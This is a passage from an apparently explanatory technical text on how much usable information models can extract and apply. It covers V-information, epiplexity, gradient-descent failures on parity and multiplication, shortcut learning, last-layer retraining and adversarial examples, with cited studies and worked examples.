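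where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. With all weights at zero, the prediction is always 50% and the loss is 1 bit. Changing a single weight slightly doesn't help, because no single bit says anything about parity. Of the four inputs that begin with 1 (100, 101, 110 and 111), two are odd and two are even. The average loss of a logistic regression is convex, meaning that it has the shape of a bowl, so a point where no small change helps is the lowest point. The best achievable loss is therefore 1 bit, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

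Next, we compute the parity and give it to the same family as a single feature, *z*. The prediction σ(*w*(*z* − ½)) approaches certainty as *w* grows. At *w* = 20 it gives the right answer a probability of 99.995%, and increasing *w* further brings the loss as close to zero as we like. The usable information is now 1 bit, the same as the mutual information, which has not changed.

Accuracy can be above chance even when usable information is zero. The rule "answer odd if at most one bit is 1" needs only a weighted sum and a threshold, and it gets six of the eight inputs right. But it fails on 000 and 111, the two inputs farthest from its threshold, where a logistic regression built on it would be most confident. Those two errors increase the loss so much that always predicting 50% gives a lower loss.

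A network with one small hidden layer can compute three-bit parity exactly, so for that family of networks the raw bits carry 1 usable bit of information about the parity. Training may not find the right weights, though, and longer parities are known to be hard to learn by gradient descent.

### Encryption and the data processing inequality

Xu and colleagues' own example is a message encrypted with RSA, a scheme whose encryption key is public. Suppose the company's contract arrives in this form. An observer with unlimited computation could work out the private key from the public one and decrypt the text, so the encrypted contract has the same mutual information with the notice period as the original. If *V* is a class of language-processing functions and *t* is decryption, then

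*I*_V(*t*(*X*) → *Y*) > *I*_V(*X* → *Y*) ≈ 0.

Decryption has created usable information without changing the mutual information. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which states that no processing can increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe their measure as violating the inequality, but the inequality limits only mutual information, and no such rule exists for usable information. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) explain that a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

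The increase occurs because processing the input effectively enlarges the family of predictors. For example, a logistic regression that receives the parity is equivalent to a more powerful predictor that receives the raw bits, computes their parity and then applies the regression. Mutual information can't rise in this way because its family already contains every computation.

The inequality limits how much of a signal can survive transmission and processing. Nobody proposed it as a measure of how easy information is to use, so a measure that disobeys it reveals no flaw in Shannon's theory. Xu and colleagues mostly accept this, calling the inequality a desirable property for analysing communication but a less appropriate one for machine learning. This is a fair objection to the word "violation", but it doesn't undermine the measure.

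Nottingham's objection that the added information comes from the choice of program is more serious. Someone who supplies the parity as a feature has already solved the problem, and a language model learns its features from far more text than the inputs they are later applied to. *V*-information measures what a family of models can do with an input in its current form, but not how much work it takes to find a better form.

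Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on which variable is being predicted from the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy and recovering them from the product is hard, so the primes carry much more usable information about the product than the product carries about them. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) showed a similar effect in transformers with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They ran rule 30, whose output looks random, for eight steps. A transformer that saw the first row and then predicted the last one reached the theoretical minimum loss. When it saw the last row first and had to predict the starting row, its loss stayed above the minimum, although the theoretical minimum for the two rows together is the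 same in either order.

### Limits of the family and limits of training

In practice, researchers estimate usable information by training models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model with the inputs and another with blank inputs, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to the correct answers on new examples. They applied this method to SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the language model T5-base, the sentence pairs carried 0.969 bits of usable information. On their own, the words the two sentences shared carried 0.289 bits, so a model can use some of the information without understanding how the sentences relate.

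An estimate of this kind may be too low, because training may not find the best predictor in the family. Xu and colleagues bound the error from a limited sample, and for typical families this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* for *N* examples. The bound doesn't cover the error that arises when training misses the best predictor.

Two different shortfalls can therefore raise a model's loss. Let *L* be the average loss of a trained model that belongs to *V*. Its excess over the minimum possible loss splits exactly:

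*L* − *H*(*Y*|*X*) = [*H*_V(*Y*|*X*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)] + [*L* − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*)].

The first bracket is what even the best predictor in the family loses, and the second is what training added by not finding that predictor. Neither can be negative. For three-bit parity, *H*(*Y*|*X*) is 0, and the split looks like this:

| Predictor | Loss of the trained model | Excess due to the family | Excess due to training |
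|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the raw bits, trained to its best | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Network with a hidden layer, still always predicting 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Logistic regression given the parity, trained to its best | almost 0 | 0 bits | almost 0 |

The first two predictors give identical outputs but need different remedies. More training would not help the logistic regression, which needs a better feature or a larger family. The network can already represent the solution, so it needs different training. One way to enlarge the family is to let a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it more computation per answer.

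For a large language model, nobody can calculate *H*_V(*Y*|*X*) directly. A low loss from any model in the family proves that the family is good enough, because the family's best predictor does at least as well. A high loss proves much less, since the family may lack a good predictor or training may have failed to find one. Constructing a solution by hand can settle which it is. Finzi and colleagues did this for rule 30 by writing the forward computation in a small programming language designed to describe what transformers can do. There is no such argument for the reverse direction, where researchers believe the family is the limit because rule 30 is hard to invert, but no one has proved that it is.

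The second bracket can also be large because the training budget ran out. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid the first *h* cells of the starting row from the model. The lowest possible loss was *h* bits. The models approached it, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with *h*, as expected if the model has to consider all 2ʰ ways of filling in the hidden cells.

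### Epiplexity

*V*-information limits the predictor but not the search for it, so the best predictor in a family may be one that no realistic training run would find. Finzi and colleagues make this criticism and propose a measure, epiplexity, with a single budget for the predictor and the search. *V*-information measures how well a family of predictors can predict a chosen answer, while epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited computation can absorb from a dataset, whatever the later task.

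Let *X* now be a whole dataset. Consider every program *P* that can assign a probability to the data within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ (1/*P*(*X*))].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to describe the data using that program. For the selected program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to this observer.

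If a secure pseudorandom generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. But an observer limited to feasible computation can't find the seed, so to that observer the output has nearly a million bits of randomness and almost no epiplexity.

No one can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method is to take the loss on each piece of training data just before the model trains on it, subtract the finished model's loss on the same piece, and add up the differences. The sum is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the losses on five successive tokens are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the finished model has a loss of 2 bits on each, the estimate is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6 bits. The area is small for random data, because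 the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is larger for data with a lot of learnable structure, because the loss keeps falling for a long time.

This method relies on a heuristic argument. A more rigorous one trains a student model on text generated by a teacher and adds up how much the two models' predictions differ at each step. It takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method usually gives values several times larger, but both methods rank datasets in mostly the same order.

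Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row in a cellular automaton after 48 steps, using three different rules. For each rule, the starting row determines the answer, and a few lines of code can generate the dataset. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the models learned almost immediately, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. The models found only apparent randomness in Rule 30. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide and interact. The models kept improving as they learned more about these patterns, so epiplexity was high.

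High epiplexity can also reflect a shortage of computation. Finzi and colleagues let a model work through rule 54's intermediate rows. On small compute budgets, this did worse than direct prediction. Above a certain budget, it suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. The model had probably learned the short rule and was applying it repeatedly, so it no longer needed a large collection of facts about the patterns.

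On natural data, models with the same budget extracted the most structure from web text, less from chess games and the least from small images, where over 99% of the information looked random. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the measure to choose and produce training data.

But Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee any particular skill, since the structure a model absorbs may be irrelevant to the task. In their chess experiment, for example, they trained models on the same games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final board and the other with the board first. Both formats contain the same information, but predicting the moves from the final board is harder, and it led to higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first model was clearly better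 than the other at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

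## Checking that training would teach the model to use it

A network that could compute the answer still needs the right weights, and developers search for them with gradient descent. At each step, this method calculates the gradient, which is how fast the average loss would change with a slight change to each individual weight. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

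Training can leave usable information unused for two reasons. Small changes towards using it may barely lower the loss, so the gradient gives almost no direction. Or the model may already have lowered the loss by learning an easier feature, so learning the harder one would lower it only a little more.

### Parity with a hidden subset

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network on random inputs of *d* bits to predict whether a randomly chosen subset of those bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The network had to learn which bits were in the subset from the inputs and labels alone. Its hidden layer had 10*d* units, enough to compute the parity of any subset. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as *d* grew, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance.

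They also proved why the gradient is so little help. Let *h*(*x*) be the correct label, 1 or −1, and *p*(*x*) the network's output. For the squared loss ½(*p* − *h*)², the gradient is

E[*p*∇*p*] − E[*h*∇*p*],

where ∇*p* lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Only the second term depends on the hidden subset, through the correlation between *h* and ∇*p*. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and no fixed quantity can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions. (Its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own mean square.) There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, so at any given weights

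Var(gradient) ≤ *G*² / 2ᵈ.

This variance measures how much the gradient differs from one hidden subset to another, and *G*² is the mean squared length of ∇*p*. For 30 bits, the gradient typically differs by no more than *G*/2¹⁵, or *G*/32,768. The network's design affects the bound only through *G*, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't solve the problem.

The training data do contain the answer. Each labelled example is an equation, modulo 2, in 30 unknowns (whether each bit belongs to the subset), and 40 random examples almost always determine all 30. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations, needs a number of examples proportional to *d* and about *d*³ steps. Elimination combines individual examples, whereas gradient descent averages over them.

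The theorem leaves open the possibility that some form of gradient descent can learn parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) argues that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The practical difficulty is with ordinary training, which uses averaged gradients and limited precision.

It also depends on how many subsets are possible. If exactly 3 of the 30 bits matter, there are only 4,060 possible subsets, and the same bound allows the gradient to differ by about *G*/64. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities of 2 to 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of the number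 of input bits, and the exponent was larger when more bits were relevant.

In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. If the networks were searching at random, some would succeed early by luck, but none did in a million trials. Barak and colleagues found that the weights changed steadily even before the rise, without visibly affecting the loss. For one simple starting point, they showed that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network will never learn a task.

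### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Multi-digit multiplication is a more familiar case. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0. Column *k* of a long multiplication adds up its digit products and the carry from the previous column:

*ĉ*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ + *r*ₖ₋₁, over all *i* + *j* = *k*.

The last digit of *ĉ*ₖ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits carry to the next column. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. When both factors have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten digit products.

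In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 such problems, each followed directly by its answer. The model got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 didn't help, and a 12-layer model did no better.

They then trained the same two-layer design using implicit chain-of-thought. The examples included the written working at first, but with each pass through the data they removed eight more tokens of it, until only the question and answer were left. This model got 100% of test problems right. At test time, both models received the same kind of input, without the working, so neither the input nor the design can explain the failure.

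Under standard training, the model quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. Unlike in the parity experiments, the gradients for these four digits weren't negligible, but following them didn't lower the loss. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A plateau in the loss isn't enough to establish this, since networks learning sparse parities also plateau before they succeed.

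Their next experiment is better evidence that the training signal was the problem. They added a second loss that penalised the model for failing to predict *ĉ*ₖ at each digit, and the two-layer model reached 99% without any written working. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2017 with sets of small images, each showing one line. The label was whether the number of lines sloping a certain way was odd or even. Training on this label alone made no progress once the sets were large enough, but adding labels for the individual slopes made training much faster.

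*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives theoretical support for this, using parities in which the number of relevant bits *k* grows in proportion to the input length. It proves that without supervision of intermediate steps, methods that use approximate gradients can't do noticeably better than chance with a feasible number of samples and training steps. But a transformer with log₂ *k* layers learns the task almost perfectly when trained with a form of implicit chain-of-thought.

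Putting spaces between digits can affect whether a model learns to multiply. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications, again without showing any working. The model got 1% of the answers right when the digits were written next to each other, and 78%, 80% and 89% in three runs with a space token between digits. The spaces add no information about the product. They may help because the model can prepare each digit of the answer at the preceding space, where it has no other digit to represent, but the experiment doesn't rule out that any extra positions would help as much. The comparison also includes only one run without spaces.

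In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that neural networks' difficulty with multiplication comes from writing the numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. Wei put the products of two binary numbers' digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair of up to 4,096 bits.

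That result is impressive, but much of the solution was in the encoding and the supervision, because the grid already contains all the digit products and training supplied the correct next state at every step. Transformers given the same grid learned each step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat the steps on larger numbers. Wei's experiment shows that the difficulty depends on the format, the architecture and the training signal together. It doesn't suggest that a model would have learned the method from ordinary training on questions and answers.

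All these failures occurred when models answered in a single pass. When Satariyan and colleagues let their model write out its working, it reached 100% within 13,000 training steps.

### Shortcuts

A model can also do well on its training objective while ignoring the information it was meant to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Standard benchmarks usually draw their training and test examples at random from the same collection, so a rule that works only because of some peculiarity of that collection will pass the test.

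They demonstrated this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A small, fully connected network classified new pictures of the same kind easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. The training pictures fitted at least three rules: judge by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the data indicates that shape is the intended rule, though people assume it is.

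The same problem arose with a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others. Although the scans showed the patients' lungs, much of the network's apparent skill came from recognising the hospital.

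### A background that is right 95% of the time

Suppose that a network has to tell cows from camels. Half of the training photographs show each animal. The animal itself always settles the answer, and the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches it in 95% of photographs. Before training, the network gives each answer a probability of 50%, so its loss is 1 bit per photograph. If it learns only the background, the best it can do is give 95% to the matching animal. Its average loss is then

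0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

The background has removed 71% of the loss, and recognising the animal can remove only the remaining 0.29 bits.

The gradient becomes weaker too. With this loss, a photograph's influence on the gradient is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. At the start, that is 0.5 for every photograph. After the network has learned the background, it is 0.05 for the matching photographs and 0.95 for the others. The average is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the gradient towards recognising the animal is about a fifth as strong as at the start. Longer training may still teach the network to recognise the animal, but a large network can also lower the loss by memorising the few exceptions.

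The background-only network is right 95% of the time on a test set with the same 95% match, but 5% of the time if we swap every background.

| Background matches in training | Loss left for the animal to remove | Accuracy of the background-only network after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 20% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 5% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 1% |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0% |

The same applies to notice periods. If thirty days is the right answer in 90% of the training contracts, a model that has learned only how common each period is can lower its average loss by just 0.63 bits by learning to read the clause.

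### Predictivity and availability

The example assumes that the network learns the background first. Whether it does depends both on how reliably the background indicates the training label and on how easily the network can extract the background from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these a feature's predictivity and its availability.

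To vary predictiveness and availability separately, they generated inputs of 100 numbers that mixed a core feature with a shortcut feature. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut was no more predictive than the core feature, but they made it more available by multiplying its values. They then compared each trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, since some reliance on an imperfect but informative feature is reasonable.

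When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive, as with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature. Linear models showed little of this bias. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and adding layers made it stronger.

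A ratio of 64 is extreme, but a ratio of 4 was enough in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, and trained ResNet-18, a common image network, to predict it. They set the availability ratio through the shapes' relative size. At a ratio of 4, the network favoured the larger shape even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks rely on them.

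A feature can also be more available because it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the networks relied entirely on the digits. This tendency to use only the simplest sufficient feature is called simplicity bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of it for networks with one hidden layer. When a linear rule separates the classes, such a network depends mainly on the single direction in the input that the rule uses, even if other, more complex features could have made it more robust.

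### Shortcuts in language inference

Researchers found some of the best-known shortcuts in datasets such as SNLI, where a model must judge a hypothesis against a premise. The task should be impossible without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple classifier only the hypothesis. It was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, while guessing would be right about a third of the time on either. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as often using "nobody" and "never" in contradictions. A test that withholds part of the input the task should require is called a partial-input baseline.

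McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to catch a different shortcut, answering "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. The shortcut fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. The models were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one, with chance at 50%. After McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to the training data, the models did well on HANS, so their architecture hadn't caused the earlier failures.

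Those figures describe models trained on a single dataset and don't carry over to today's large language models, but the method of withholding text does. *Generative Gap Filling* withheld a clause from each contract, which rarely stopped models from answering correctly. *CL-bench* withheld the reference material, which almost always did. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that a model used the text on *CL-bench*, but not on *Generative Gap Filling*.

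### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on four datasets with known shortcuts:

- **Waterbirds**: waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of the training images.
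- **CelebA**: photographs of celebrities, classified by whether their hair is blond. Blond men make up 1% of the data.
- **MultiNLI**: sentence pairs in which negation words are associated with contradiction.
- **CivilComments**: online comments, classified as toxic or not, some of which mention a group such as women or Muslims.

The researchers first trained a network in the ordinary way, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. They then replaced its last layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer, and trained only the new layer on a small, separate set of examples. In this set, every combination of label and shortcut was equally common, so the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

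The most informative score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the network handles worst:

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

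These results match or approach those of the best methods of the time, some of which retrained the whole network. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested ordinarily trained networks on Waterbirds images with a plain grey background. A network trained on images in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched background scored 94% on the grey images, compared with 38.4% on the originals. Both could recognise the birds but gave the backgrounds too much weight. However, they may have learned to recognise birds during pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes many birds.

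A further experiment used no pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder feature in its bottom half, which was another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. The bottom half determined the label, and the top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. At 95% and 99%, logistic regression could recover the harder feature from the network's last hidden layer almost as accurately as a network trained on that feature alone.

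When the top digit matched the label perfectly in training, the networks used only that digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. Logistic regression could still recover the bottom digit or the clothing accurately, but the vehicle much less well. Some of this success has little to do with learning the harder feature. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, then tried to recover the bottom half, and reached accuracies of 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. Training on both halves with a perfect match clearly improved on this control only for the bottom digits, where accuracy was 99%.

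Last-layer retraining is therefore most promising when the training data contain some exceptions to the shortcut and the intended feature isn't vastly more complex than the shortcut. It also requires examples whose groups are known, so someone must have identified the shortcut already.

### Where in the network shortcuts arise

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) found that shortcuts involve layers before the last one, even though retraining only the last layer can succeed. To measure how much each part of a network contributed to the extra errors on clean test images, they divided four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on data without it. The shortcuts were a watermark, the Waterbirds backgrounds, and the link between sex and hair colour in CelebA.

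No single block accounted for the whole effect. The earlier blocks mostly made the shortcut feature easier to use, while the later ones mostly lost the features needed for clean images. Still, in pretrained networks with the shortcut present in nearly all training images, retraining the last layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the shortcut had raised the error rate from 2.1% to 18.2%, and retraining the last layer removed about two thirds of that increase. The remaining third came from the earlier layers.

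### Three checks for shortcuts

Anyone who can run a model on a set of labelled examples can look for shortcuts without examining the training data.

One check is to test the model on examples where relying on a suspected cue gives the wrong answer. If a model might be identifying animals by the background, the test images can show cows on sand and camels on grass. For contracts, the test set can consist of ones with unusual notice periods. A model that uses the intended information should score about the same as before, while one that depends on the cue will do much worse, possibly worse than chance. This check covers only the cues someone has thought of.

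Another test is to remove the relevant part of the input, for example by deleting clause 14 and asking for the notice period again, or by cutting the animal out of the photograph. If the model is still right more often than it would be by always giving the most common answer, it has another source of information. But the edit can introduce a clue. When Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the top digit in their images, they noted that a network might treat the empty space as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

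**Rare groups need separate scores**, because an average can hide almost complete failure on a small group. Blond men are 1% of CelebA, so getting 53% of them wrong lowers the average by only about half a percentage point. Rare groups also need enough test examples. A score of 75% has a standard error of about 10 points with 20 examples and about 3 points with 200.

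## Altering the input to see what the model relies on

Swapping backgrounds or deleting a clause tests only the cues that someone has thought of. A program can instead search for changes to the input that expose mistakes. The model's output may change when the correct answer hasn't, as when it reports a different notice period because someone reformatted a heading. Or the output may stay the same when the correct answer has changed, as when the model still answers "sixty days" after someone edits clause 14 to say forty-five.

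### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. In their published examples for AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the network classified every altered picture as an ostrich, although the pictures looked the same as before. A typical pixel changed by about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

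A picture altered to make a network misclassify it is called an adversarial example. A person still names the right object from the same pixels the network receives, so the information is present even though the network's output is wrong.

Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet the model's accuracy was still 51%. Changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen to make the model fail, reduced accuracy to 0%, so poor image quality doesn't explain the errors. Digits altered to fool one model also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, and some fooled networks trained on entirely different images.

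### Many small changes to a linear score

An early suspicion was that deep networks are vulnerable because they are extremely non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a linear model can have the problem. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results, then answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If no input may change by more than ε, the score falls furthest when every change opposes the sign of its weight. It then falls by

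ε × *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the average size of the weights.

A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If each weight has size 0.01 and each pixel changes by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. A score of 1.5 becomes −0.5, and the answer changes from "cat" to "dog", although each pixel changes by only about five brightness levels.

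If the changes had random signs instead, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth as much. Someone who tested this classifier only with random noise would conclude that it was stable.

Goodfellow and colleagues found the same weakness in a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white.

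Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. In one experiment, it reduced a non-linear network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%. The network had not learned to resist these alterations during ordinary training because errors on them were never penalised.

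It is less clear that linearity explains the problem in deep networks. Many of these networks are linear in pieces, like a curve built from short straight lines, and the linear explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction, and concluded that the assumption is false. The number of pieces doesn't by itself show how sharply the slope changes between them, so the linear explanation may still be roughly right for some networks. The arithmetic above still shows that tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer without any complicated behaviour in the model.

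### Excessive invariance

A good classifier has to ignore some changes, such as a dog moving from the left of a photograph to the right. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied classifiers that also ignore changes that matter. If *D*(*x*) is the classifier's answer for an input *x* and *o*(*x*) is the right answer, the failure is a pair of inputs with

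*D*(*x*) = *D*(*x*′) but *o*(*x*) ≠ *o*(*x*′).

In an ordinary network, this could happen because some layer discarded the relevant part of the image. Jacobsen and colleagues ruled that out by building invertible networks, whose exact input can be calculated from the final layer. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the network used 1,000 of the final layer's numbers as class scores and ignored the rest. Its error rate was 29.5%, similar to those of several standard networks of the time (24.7% to 30.4%).

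They then combined the class scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. They could give almost any set of scores to almost any picture this way. They got much the same result with ResNet-152, an ordinary network that isn't invertible, by searching for images with matching scores.

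Mutual information helps to explain this. Write *S* for the class scores and *N* for the unused numbers. Nothing is lost on the way to the final layer, so

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *I*(*S*;*Y*) + *I*(*N*;*Y*|*S*).

The last term is the information about the label that the unused numbers add once the scores are known. Training increases only *I*(*S*;*Y*). Once the scores settle the label, the loss doesn't push the network to use further evidence, just as it wouldn't if the background always matched the animal. In one experiment, a second classifier trained on the unused numbers did better than the network's own scores. The information had survived every layer in a form that a classifier could extract, but the network's output didn't depend on it. A model can fail this way even if it retains the whole input, as language models almost always do with their prompts.

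The mixed images are artificial, so they are weak evidence of how often the failure occurs with ordinary photographs. A second test was closer to what might happen in use. Jacobsen and colleagues marked each handwritten digit in the training set with a single pixel whose position indicated its class. Two networks trained in the ordinary way made no errors on the marked digits. Without the pixel, their error rates were 57% and 74%, although the digits hadn't changed.

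Jacobsen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for leaving class information in the unused numbers. This cut the invertible network's error rate from 57% to 35% when the shortcut was a pixel, but only from 74% to 60% when it was a background texture.

### Useful features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network that misclassifies an adversarial example is often using real evidence that people can't see. This can make the error look like a failure to use the evidence in the image.

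They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, adjusted to average zero. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. The linear score above is an example. If *y* times the score averages 1.5 on ordinary images, the score predicts the label well, but changing each pixel by 0.02 can lower the average to −0.5.

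To test whether networks learn such features from real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only non-robust features matched the labels:

1. They took a training photograph, for example of a dog, and chose a target class, such as cat. In one version they chose the target at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog became a cat.
2. They altered the photograph imperceptibly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
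3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", which looks like a plain mistake to a person.
4. They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and with a simplified version of ImageNet:

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet test images |
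|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

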